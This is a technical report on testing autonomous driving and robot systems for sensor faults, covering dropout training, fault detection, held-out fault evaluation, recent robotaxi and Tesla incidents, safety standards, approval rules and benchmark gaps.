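The overall score is the nuScenes detection score (NDS). Half of it is mean average precision (mAP), the measure of how well a detector finds objects, averaged over ten classes such as cars and pedestrians. The other half measures how accurately it describes them:

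NDS = ½ × mAP + ½ × average of (1 − error)

The five errors cover position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a vehicle is parked. They are measured only on objects that the detector found, so a missed pedestrian lowers the mAP half of the score but not the accuracy half. Without lidar, the mAP half fell by a third and the accuracy half by only about a tenth, so the overall score kept 79.7% of its original value.

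Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the system preserves "essential safety margins", but they did not test any driving. A detector that still finds 90% of the objects around a car may miss one in its lane, and the car may crash. An average over object classes can also hide a collapse in accuracy for one class. Even with every sensor working, the detector's average precision ranged from 93.4% for pedestrians to 32.8% for construction vehicles. The paper also gives two average position errors for the full model on the same data, 0.22 and 0.62 metres, and only the smaller one is consistent with the reported score.

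Dropout training does not explain the camera result either. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested BEVFusion-MIT, an ordinary detector trained without dropout, on the same dataset. It kept 88% of its NDS without cameras but scored zero without lidar.

### Losing lidar with six working cameras

Bird's-eye-view detectors such as BEVFusion-MIT combine data from all their sensors into one map of the surroundings seen from above. Zhang and colleagues tested three such detectors without lidar, and all three scored 0.0 mAP even though their six cameras were working. The researchers think this is probably because the network relies on lidar during training and never learns to manage with cameras alone, and because the empty lidar features then spoil the shared map.

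Their remedy, Grace-BEV, adds a camera pathway that does not use lidar at all. A small network decides how much weight to give this pathway and how much to give one guided by lidar. Training has three stages:

1. Train the camera pathway alone.
2. Freeze the pathways and train the parts that combine them. Half the examples have both sensor types, a quarter have no lidar and a quarter have no cameras.
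3. Train everything together with the same proportions.

The table compares mAP for BEVFusion-MIT with and without these changes.

| Version | All sensors | No lidar | No cameras | Lidar sees only a 120° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 | 20.2 |
| Dropout only | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 | 11.8 |
| Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 | 41.1 |

Dropout alone lowered the detector's score by almost 11 points in normal conditions and made it perform worse without cameras, one of the two faults it had trained on. Grace-BEV improved every score, but the order of training was essential. When the researchers trained the whole design at once, it scored 41.6 with all sensors and 4.8 without lidar.

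The poor result for plain dropout may be specific to this kind of detector. CMT, an existing detector with a different design and about twice as many parameters, was trained with the same proportions of missing sensors. It scored 69.7 with all sensors working and 37.8 without lidar, which is better than any version of Grace-BEV. Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, added dropout to two models that draw road maps from sensor data, and the models' accuracy with all sensors working rose by 1.6 and 0.4 points.

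Even when training works, the remaining sensors limit what it can achieve. Without lidar, Grace-BEV scored 32.8, almost the same as the 32.6 of a camera-only detector and less than half the normal score. A car in that state shouldn't drive as it normally would. If every sensor is degraded, very little can be recovered. In the heaviest simulated snow, Grace-BEV raised the score from 0.5 to 2.5.

### MuViS-C: training and detection together

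MuViS-C, a sensor-fault benchmark by Brandt and colleagues, shows more directly how training and detection interact. Its nine datasets range from air quality to motor racing. Each test applies one of ten faults to one sensor: a constant offset, two kinds of drift, noise, outliers, two kinds of wrong scaling, two kinds of clipping, or a stuck value. Each fault has 20 severity levels.

The researchers tested six ordinary models, then applied three training methods to one of them, a transformer. The first was sensor dropout. The second, adversarial training, adds small disturbances chosen to do the most harm. In the third, the network first learns to reconstruct clean readings from faulty ones.

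The table shows average errors calculated from the published results, scaled so that the ordinary transformer's error on clean data is 1. In the last column, a perfect detector has identified the faulty sensor, and the system replaces that sensor's reading with the average from the training data.

| Model | Sensors working | One sensor faulty | Fault detected, reading replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
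| Ordinary transformer | 1.00 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| With sensor dropout | 1.27 | 1.88 | 1.31 |
| With adversarial training | 1.33 | 1.66 | 1.69 |
| With reconstruction training | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| XGBoost (decision trees), no fault training | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.48 |

Detection alone did not help the ordinary transformer, because it had not been trained to handle replaced readings. Dropout alone slightly increased the error under faults. Using both gave the smallest error under faults in the table. The combination works because the detector converts many kinds of fault into a missing sensor, the one fault the model was trained to handle.

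All three training methods made the transformer 20% to 33% worse on inputs without faults. For dropout, the masks may be part of the cause. They made every combination of available sensors equally likely, so with nine sensors, all of them were available in only one training example in 511. Zhang and colleagues kept all sensors in half their examples.

A reliable detector may avoid this trade-off. The system could use the ordinary model while everything works and switch to the dropout model when the detector reports a fault. On these figures, the error would be 1.00 in normal conditions and 1.31 under a fault. Brandt and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and with a real detector the system would use the wrong model whenever the detector made a mistake. They also tested only one faulty sensor at a time and applied the training methods to only one kind of model.

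### How a machine can notice a fault

The simplest detector is a timeout, which triggers when no new data have arrived for a set time. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) describes one on a miniature car whose neural network runs on a separate computer and communicates over Wi-Fi. If a picture is late, the car holds its last safe command. If no new command arrives for 500 milliseconds, the controller on the car sets the target speed to zero and the car coasts.

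In twelve sessions, the longest gap between pictures was 1.04 seconds. The car had no collisions and nobody had to intervene, but it was moving at only 0.15 metres per second. At that speed it covered 7.5 centimetres in half a second, compared with 7 metres for a car at 50 km/h. A car at normal speeds can therefore reasonably hold its last command only very briefly, especially in a bend, where the correct steering angle soon changes.

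A timeout also misses a frozen camera image that keeps arriving with new timestamps, because the network still produces commands from it on time. Comparing successive images can catch this, since noise in a real camera makes two identical images very unlikely. In a simulator without noise, though, the same check will give a false alarm whenever the car waits at a red light.

Cross-checks compare sensors with each other. If the wheel sensor reads 14 metres per second and the camera image isn't changing, one of them is probably wrong. It usually takes a third sensor to tell which one to ignore, and a shared cause can still make all three wrong.

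*Detect, Reject, Correct* (2020) trains a network to detect corrupted sensors on a simulated robot arm with a camera, a force sensor and joint sensors. The network tries to reconstruct each sensor's data from a representation that combines them all. If the reconstruction error for one sensor is large, the robot treats that sensor as corrupted and relies on the others.

Reconstruction error can also serve as an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data. Such detectors can recognise faults that nobody listed, but a detector that examines one picture at a time will treat a frozen picture of an ordinary street as normal. And if developers add black pictures to the training data and then fit the detector to the same data, black pictures stop looking unusual, so the detector should learn from fault-free data only.

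A detector can also help correct the agent's actions instead of stopping it. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026), a small network trained on simulated faults uses the robot's recent movement to identify whether one of its joints is faulty, and which one. A second network uses this information to correct the commands of the model controlling the robot, without changing that model.

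### False alarms against missed faults

Every detector has a setting that trades false alarms against missed faults. In an invented example, a fleet of cars drives a million hours and a camera freezes once every 10,000 hours, so there are 100 freezes.

| Setting | Freezes caught | Freezes missed | Needless stops | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
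| Strict | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |

The right setting depends on how often the fault occurs. The sensitive setting catches nine more freezes than the strict one but causes 9,900 more needless stops. If one needless stop in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision, those extra stops cause about ten collisions. Catching nine more freezes prevents at most nine collisions, so the strict setting is slightly safer. If freezes were ten times as common, the sensitive setting would catch 90 more of them for the same number of needless stops and would probably be much safer.

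At ten pictures a second, a detector that wrongly flags one normal picture in 1,000 gives 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring several suspicious pictures in a row removes many of these, but a vehicle at 50 km/h travels another 7 metres for every half second of added delay. Couto and colleagues faced the same trade-off between false alarms and delay, since a much shorter timeout would have triggered on ordinary Wi-Fi delays.

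False alarms are less disruptive if the car slows at the first suspicious image and stops only if the fault lasts. A tester should then measure both stages, including how often the car slows when there is no fault.

### Which faults suit which answer

Sensor dropout helps most when data are missing and can do harm when data are present but wrong. Hao and colleagues measured how much of their normal accuracy the two map-drawing models kept under 13 faults. With dropout, HIMap kept 87% instead of 63% when cameras failed, but 72% instead of 77% when the camera and lidar data were misaligned. MapTR improved from 79% to 82% for failed cameras and fell from 69% to 57% for misalignment. Dropout also made both models less accurate in fog. It trains a model only with sensors that are working or absent, so the model doesn't learn to discount bad data from a sensor that is still running.

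| Situation | Better answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One of several overlapping cameras goes black | Train for it, and report the fault | Other sensors still show the scene |
| The only forward camera goes black | Detect it and stop | Nothing else shows what is ahead |
| A camera freezes | Detect it, then treat the picture as missing | The old picture looks normal |
| A sensor moves out of position | Cross-check it, then correct or ignore it | Dropout can make this worse |
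| Heavy snow blinds every sensor | Slow down and stop | No sensor is left to rely on |
| A sensor fails on a walking or flying robot | Train for it | The robot cannot simply stop |
| An opponent stands still | Train against varied opponents | No sensor has failed, and stopping would lose the game |

Even where training is the better answer, developers have to test for side effects like those blackout training had on the robot arm.

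### Faults to keep out of training

If a test contains only faults that the agent trained on, a good score may show only that the agent has memorized them. In use, it will also encounter faults that nobody listed, and the only way to estimate how well it will handle them is to test it on faults left out of its training.

Training an agent with one sensor missing can make it more dependent on another. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of a detector with the cameras removed in half the examples and the lidar always present. Without lidar, that version scored 5.2, against 32.8 with balanced training. The opposite version, which never lost its cameras in training, scored 34.8 without them, against 56.2 for the original detector, which had no dropout training.

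*From Faults to Features* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the reconstruction training later used in MuViS-C, reports a similar result. Its model estimates how fast a racing car is sliding sideways. A version trained on only one fault, readings replaced by their average, handled that fault best. But on a new track, it handled a constant offset worse than a model without that training.

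The main version of their model was trained on three kinds of fault: average values, offsets and noise. It also did well on a doubled reading, a fault it had not been trained on. This result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because a doubled reading looks much like an offset over a short period, and the researchers found that training on offsets was critical for handling it. They also tried the model in a self-driving Lexus. With a faulty wheel-speed sensor, the car stayed on course, whereas it crossed the track limits when driven by a model that had not been trained on faults. But that test used only the three kinds of fault from training, and the car still became unstable when the forward-speed sensor failed.

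A tester should therefore hold out whole families of faults. Holding out only the highest severity of a trained fault, or a similar fault, will make the agent look better prepared than it is. Freezing is a reasonable fault to hold out when training uses blackouts, and on the robot arm the benefit of blackout training partly carried over to it. *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (2019) tests models with a different number of failed sensors than in training, including larger numbers. This is a useful extra test, though the kind of fault stays the same.

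A held-out fault also loses its value as a test once developers use its results to adjust the agent. Brandt and colleagues tuned the adversarial training for MuViS-C using only three of the ten faults, at a few severities and on one randomly chosen sensor, which kept most of the benchmark out of the tuning.

Leaving a fault known to be dangerous out of training to get a cleaner test could make the deployed agent less safe. Developers can avoid this by training several trial versions, each without one family of faults, and testing each version on the family it missed. The results indicate how well the training method prepares an agent for faults it hasn't trained on, and the deployed version can still train on every known fault. With ten families, this takes ten extra training runs, which require little compute for a small sensor model but a lot for a large driving model.

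## Self-driving cars: incidents with unusual inputs and what the rules require

On public roads, driving systems meet conditions that nobody deliberately excluded from their training. Recent cases in the United States involved smoke, glare, dark traffic lights and closed freeway lanes. Neither the companies nor the regulators have reported a broken sensor in any of these cases. In each case, either the scene hid information the car needed, or the car had a clear view and responded badly.

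A crash alone doesn't show that the developer left out a test. The developer may have run the test and misread the result, or the software may have passed in a simulator and then failed on the road. Only test records or a statement from the developer can establish whether the test was left out.

### Smoke over a fire scene

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, drove into an active fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox identified no injuries. It gave this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Manufacturers must file a Part 573 report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, when they recall vehicles.

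Zoox says the defective software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The company first strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires, then released new software to all 105 vehicles in its public fleet on 15 July. Zoox says the update improves an "existing capability" to detect smoke, so its engineers had considered smoke before the incident. It does not describe how they had tested for it, and the form's field for the cause is blank.

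Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, but its fleet is so small that this is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Driverless cars had also obstructed emergency crews in other ways. A week before the recall became public, the top US vehicle safety official told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of such interference (Reuters, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, 2026).

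### Glare, and warnings that came too late

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras, while a human driver must keep watching the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD software in October 2024, after four reported crashes. It had counted nine, one of them fatal, when it closed the first stage of the investigation with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

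At 100 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds to look up and start braking will have travelled 56 metres by then, so an alert one second before impact comes too late.

Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

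Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. That makes any failure rate based on these records less reliable, because the missing crashes may not resemble the ones Tesla found.

On the day it closed the first stage, NHTSA opened a more detailed engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and includes six more incidents. Opening the analysis does not mean that NHTSA has found the cars defective. NHTSA does not describe Tesla's own tests in either document, so it is unknown whether Tesla had tested these conditions before the crashes.

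### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. A dark traffic light is more like a motionless opponent than a failed camera, because the car's sensors detect it accurately but the light gives no signal.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had prepared its cars for dark signals, which they treat as four-way stops. Sometimes, though, the cars request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for it before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages.

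At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

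Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If cars send 30 requests a minute, hardly any wait for long, but if they send 50, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach a worker. A test with a single car at a dark junction would not reveal this delay.

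The city's account is more serious than Waymo's. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

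Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents. The city warns that its records are incomplete and that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction helps in deciding what to repair, but a tester has to examine the cars and their remote support together, because the cars' response to a dark signal included waiting for a person. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis also blocked others, and clearing them may require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the operator treats every car as independent.

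Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Waymo called the circumstances a "novel challenge" but did not say whether it had ever tested for a city-wide outage. San Francisco replied that large power cuts and earthquakes will happen, regardless of how companies describe them. The city wants regulators to require operators to test their emergency plans with public agencies, in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road.

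### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo recalled 3,871 cars over two groups of incidents in construction zones, which it describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

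According to Waymo, the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise a row of cones is a perception problem, but a better camera would not help a car that recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid something else, because its software has ranked the two dangers badly.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June. By the end of the month, all its driverless cars had new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. The measures Waymo took after Phoenix had not prevented a related failure a month later. The filing contains no information about earlier tests.

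The construction-zone incidents belong with the normal but hard situations, not with degenerate inputs. Construction zones are not especially rare, and the cones and signs carried the information the cars needed.

The table shows what a test aimed at each problem might look like.

| Incident | Sensors | What went wrong | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, smoke | No fault reported, view obscured | The car entered a scene that it could not see properly | Smoke that thickens as the car approaches, with and without cones |
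| Tesla, poor visibility | No fault reported, picture degraded | Late or missing warnings | Low sun and a slow vehicle ahead, measuring the time between alert and contact |
| Waymo, dark lights | No fault reported | Cars waited for delayed answers | Hundreds of simulated cars sharing a limited remote staff |
| Waymo, closed lanes | No fault reported | The car misread the closure or gave it too little priority | Varied cones and signs, with a second hazard nearby |

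Blacking out or freezing a camera would not test the last two problems, and a blackout covers only the extreme case of smoke or glare. These incidents are therefore a reason to add partial losses and unusual scenes to a test suite, but they don't show how often cameras go black or freeze on the road.

### The operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a developer has designed a driving system for, such as certain roads, speeds, areas, weather and times of day. The ODD's legal importance depends on the type of system. According to the UN rules on driver assistance, an automated driving system must manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD without further input from the driver, while a driver assistance system only helps and the driver remains responsible. The robotaxis are automated driving systems, and Tesla's supervised system is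 a driver assistance system.

Another Waymo recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), shows how a company can use a car's operating limits as a safety measure. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the conditions in which all 3,791 affected cars could operate. When it filed the recall in May, it was still developing the final remedy.

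Narrowing the ODD reduces risk quickly and is often sensible, but it doesn't change how the car responds to a flood. It works only if the operator can predict where floods will occur, which is difficult when, for example, a burst water main floods a street on a dry day. Zoox's first measure after the smoke incident has the same weakness, because the operator has to learn of a fire before it can keep cars away.

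A developer can exclude snow from a car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to drive, but a camera can still fail on a sunny afternoon. Sensor failures therefore need tests inside the ODD. To test conditions outside it, the tester should start a trip in permitted conditions, change them on the way, and check whether the car recognises the change and what it does next.

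### Two safety standards and a dirty lens

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as built but are not good enough, because the specification is incomplete or the technology performs too poorly in some conditions. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road while using an assistance system.

A muddy camera lens can involve both standards.

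| What goes wrong | Standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mud covers part of the lens | ISO 21448 | The camera works, but road dirt limits what it can show |
| The electric pump that should wash the lens fails | ISO 26262 | An electrical part has malfunctioned |
| A software bug stops the program that detects dirt | ISO 26262 | The program no longer does what its specification requires |
| The learned model steers badly on the muddy picture | Mainly ISO 21448 | The computer runs the model correctly, but the model is not good enough for this input |

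A problem can go untested when each of two teams assumes the other has dealt with it. Engineers who list electronic failures may leave out mud on the lens, while those who study difficult weather may assume the lens is clean. A frozen picture concerns both teams, because its cause falls under ISO 26262 but whether a learned model keeps driving depends largely on its training. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components.

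ISO 26262 recommends fault injection, most strongly for the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Neither standard sets a minimum score for a driving model given a black or muddy camera image. The standards have legal force only if a law or contract refers to them.

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) identifies two ways in which learned driving systems fit ISO 26262 badly. The usual development process links every written requirement to a test, but in a learned system the training data act as the requirements. If the data contain no images taken through muddy lenses, there may be no written requirement about them, and so no visible gap in the list of tests. The standard also rates how easily people could avoid the harm, and this rating is hard to apply when the car has no driver.

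Their remedy is to assign the safety requirements to a separate monitor that uses no machine learning. The monitor shuts down the learned system if its outputs or state become unsafe, and a simpler backup then stops the car. The backup's task is easier because it lasts only a few seconds. But the monitor still needs a rule that covers the fault. A rule against speeding, for example, would not catch a car driving at the legal speed while its camera image is frozen.

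### What approval rules require

The law in December 2026 contains few fixed tests for failed sensors.

| Rule | Status | Is a sensor-failure test mandatory? | Who runs it? | What counts as a pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | In force since 2021 | A failure test is, but the failed unit need not be a sensor | The approval authority or its technical service | The response matches the manufacturer's failure analysis and supports its safety concept |
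| UN Regulation 185, automated driving systems | Draft, not in force | The draft relies little on fixed tests | The manufacturer supplies evidence, and the authority assesses it | The authority accepts the safety case |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, fully automated vehicles | In force since 2022 | Same approach as Regulation 157 | The approval authority or its technical service | Same approach, within a wider safety assessment |
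| US federal rules | Voluntary guidance, with new standards in preparation | No | The manufacturer, if it chooses to | No federal criterion |

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways while a driver remains available to take over. Since 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. The system must check itself for failures, and it must have a strategy, such as slowing down or returning control to the driver, for conditions that reduce its detection range. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must stop the car, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², the same limit as in the example specification for a blacked-out front camera.

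During approval, the authority simulates a failure in at least one unit by feeding false signals into the system. It does not test several failures at once. The authority could therefore simulate a failure only in a steering component and approve the system without blacking out a camera. It also runs track tests, for example with another car cutting in, but with working sensors.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it requires the system to diagnose its own faults and carries over the test of at least one failed unit. It also suggests a benchmark of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Showing from driving alone, at 95% confidence, that a system meets this benchmark would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need more than eight years.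 Similarly, Koopman and Wagner found that showing, at the same confidence, that a vehicle matches New York taxis' rate of deaths and serious injuries would take about 401 million test miles without such a crash.

The proposed UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems much more broadly. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It becomes law unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object within six months, so it can't become law before the end of January 2027.

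According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft relies less on strict tests and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring after approval. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must examine the safety management, and that test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers performance in failures as well as in normal and critical situations, so a manufacturer can't ignore failed sensors.

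A parallel global technical regulation is meant for countries with other regulatory systems, including the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but notes that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

A good argument for this approach is that a fixed list of faults would soon be out of date, and developers could train their systems to pass it. But without fixed limits, two authorities can reach different decisions from the same blackout results, and the outcome depends heavily on how well the assessor questions the evidence.

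In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a car before sale. None of these standards contains a sensor-failure test for automated driving systems. NHTSA acts mainly after vehicles are on sale, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on an update to its voluntary guidance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It also hopes to finish broader competency standards for driverless vehicles before the current presidential term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

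Exemptions give NHTSA some more control. Zoox, for instance, had to report the smoke incident under an exemption programme, even though nobody was hurt. NHTSA (2026) has since granted the company an exemption that runs until 31 July 2028.

### Questions for a developer

An assessor can use these rules and incidents to ask for specific evidence.

1. **How does the vehicle recognise that it has left its ODD?** Waymo's flood restrictions and Zoox's fire restrictions depend on advance information. Ask for runs in which the water or smoke appears without warning.
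2. **Who is responsible for a dirty lens?** The analyses under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 should both mention it, and at least one should lead to a driving test.
3. **Which units have you failed, and which have you not?** Regulation 157 requires only one failed unit and no combinations. Ask for a blackout and a freeze of each camera, and for faults that share a cause, such as a common power supply.
4. **How much time does a warning leave?** In the Tesla crashes, some alerts came immediately before the impact. Ask for the shortest warning times and the number of missed warnings, because an average can hide both.
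5. **Which past incidents would the latest update have changed?** Tesla's answer was three of nine at most. The developer should have an explanation for each of the others.
6. **Can you find every relevant incident in your own records?** Tesla could not do so consistently. Ask the developer to search for a known event and show that the search finds it.
7. **What happens when many vehicles need help at once?** The San Francisco power cut calls for a test of the whole fleet, with realistic staffing and slow or missing answers.
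8. **How quickly can someone move a stopped vehicle?** A minimal risk condition was little use to the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. Ask for measured times, including how long emergency dispatchers wait on the hotline.
9. **Which variations did you test after the last repair?** Waymo's measures after Phoenix did not prevent the Bay Area incidents. A repair should pass with different signs, cone patterns and nearby hazards, as well as in a replay of the original event.
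10. **How do you know that the simulator is realistic enough?** The draft UN rules require credible test environments. On the Volkswagen Passat, artificial raindrops did not stop a driving model that real rain later stopped, so ask for a comparison with real sensor data.
11. **What did your tests show before the incident?** None of the published documents on these incidents answers this. Dated test plans and results would show whether the developer had left the case out, had tested it too gently, or had seen the failure and released the software anyway.

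## Why test suites leave these inputs out

Companies rarely publish their test plans, but research benchmarks have public rules. The main benchmarks for driving, robot arms and Atari games leave out failed sensors and inactive opponents. Separate robustness benchmarks include some of these inputs, but most of those benchmarks test software that interprets recordings rather than agents that act.

### What the main benchmarks include

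*Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of the CARLA simulator's public contest, allows an agent up to eight cameras, two lidars and four radars. The routes include rain, fog and night, and the rules penalise collisions, traffic offences and driving too slowly, but they list no sensor faults. Bench2Drive, which also runs in CARLA, has five short routes for each of 44 types of traffic scene, in varied weather and towns.

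NAVSIM v2 uses recordings of real drives. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes its two stages. The model plans four seconds of driving from real pictures, then plans again from computer-generated pictures of places where it might have ended up.

| Benchmark | Missing sensor | Frozen sensor | Inactive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 (driving) | No | No | Only as an ordinary obstacle |
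| Bench2Drive (driving) | No | No | Only as an ordinary obstacle |
| NAVSIM v2 (driving) | No | No | Only as an ordinary obstacle |
| LIBERO (robot arm) | No | No | No other agent takes part |
| Atari games, usual settings | No | No | No |

Stopped vehicles are a normal part of traffic and appear in driving models' training, so they are a much weaker test than a Pong opponent that suddenly stands still. The evidence for LIBERO is indirect, because it comes from researchers who tested robot arms with black or frozen images and had to add those faults themselves.

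The usual Atari settings do include one disturbance, which is a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the agent's previous action, according to Blüml and colleagues. The agent has to cope with unreliable controls, but the screen image it receives is always intact and its opponents always behave as programmed.

### What Bench2Drive would record if a camera failed

Adding a camera blackout to Bench2Drive without changing how runs are scored would produce misleading results. According to *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), the official rule counts a run as a success only if the car completes the route with no infraction other than driving too slowly. A car that loses its camera feed and stops safely would therefore fail, just like one that crashes.

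Bench2Drive's comfort score has the opposite problem. In October 2026, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reported that it mostly measures how long a car stands still (correlation 0.97 across eight models). The score counts each second of a run as comfortable if acceleration, turning and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) stay within limits. But the code is written for ten measurements a second when there are 20, which doubles the jerk, and it compares degrees with limits set in radians, which inflates the turning values about 57-fold. As a result, nearly every second of driving counts as uncomfortable and every second of standing still counts as comfortable. A car that drives for 10 seconds and then stands still for 60 would score about 60/70, or 86%.

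| Model | Time standing still | Original comfort score | Corrected comfort score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 48% | 46.0 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 46% | 39.3 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
| PDM-Lite | 20% | 22.8 | 35.8 | 96.6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7% | 7.8 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

Correcting the code reduced the correlation with standing still only to 0.66. Scoring comfort by distance instead of time reduced it to 0.06.

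A steering problem in Bench2Drive matters more for blackout tests. Its default controller converts the planned path that some models output into steering, but Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that it often steers towards the route planner's target point instead, in more than half of all frames in some scenarios. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's hardly changed. These are the only two of the eight models that use the default controller.

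In a test that blacks out UniAD's cameras, the controller's substitute steering could keep the car on the road, and the tester would wrongly credit the model. Anyone who adds camera faults to Bench2Drive should switch off the substitute steering first.

### Benchmarks built for failed sensors

Several benchmarks specifically test sensor faults. *RoboBEV* (2023) tests detectors that combine several cameras into a bird's-eye view. Its "camera crash" test removes two, four or five cameras continuously, and its "frame lost" test randomly drops cameras on each frame. The extended version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), adds complete sensor failures for models that use both cameras and lidar. In *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024), camera crashes and lost frames were difficult for all eight camera-only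 models that draw road maps. *MSC-Bench* (2025) applies 16 faults to ten detection and map-drawing models, which were particularly vulnerable when faults affected cameras and lidar together.

These four benchmarks score what a model perceives in a recording, so they cannot show what a car would do next. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it tests agents that steer robots through simulated buildings. Its blackout test replaces whole pictures with black ones at random. Success fell by 22% to 27% for three agents that used only colour cameras. Of two agents that also measured depth, one lost 15% and the other nothing. However, the blackouts are intermittent, and *NavTrust* does not test frozen pictures.

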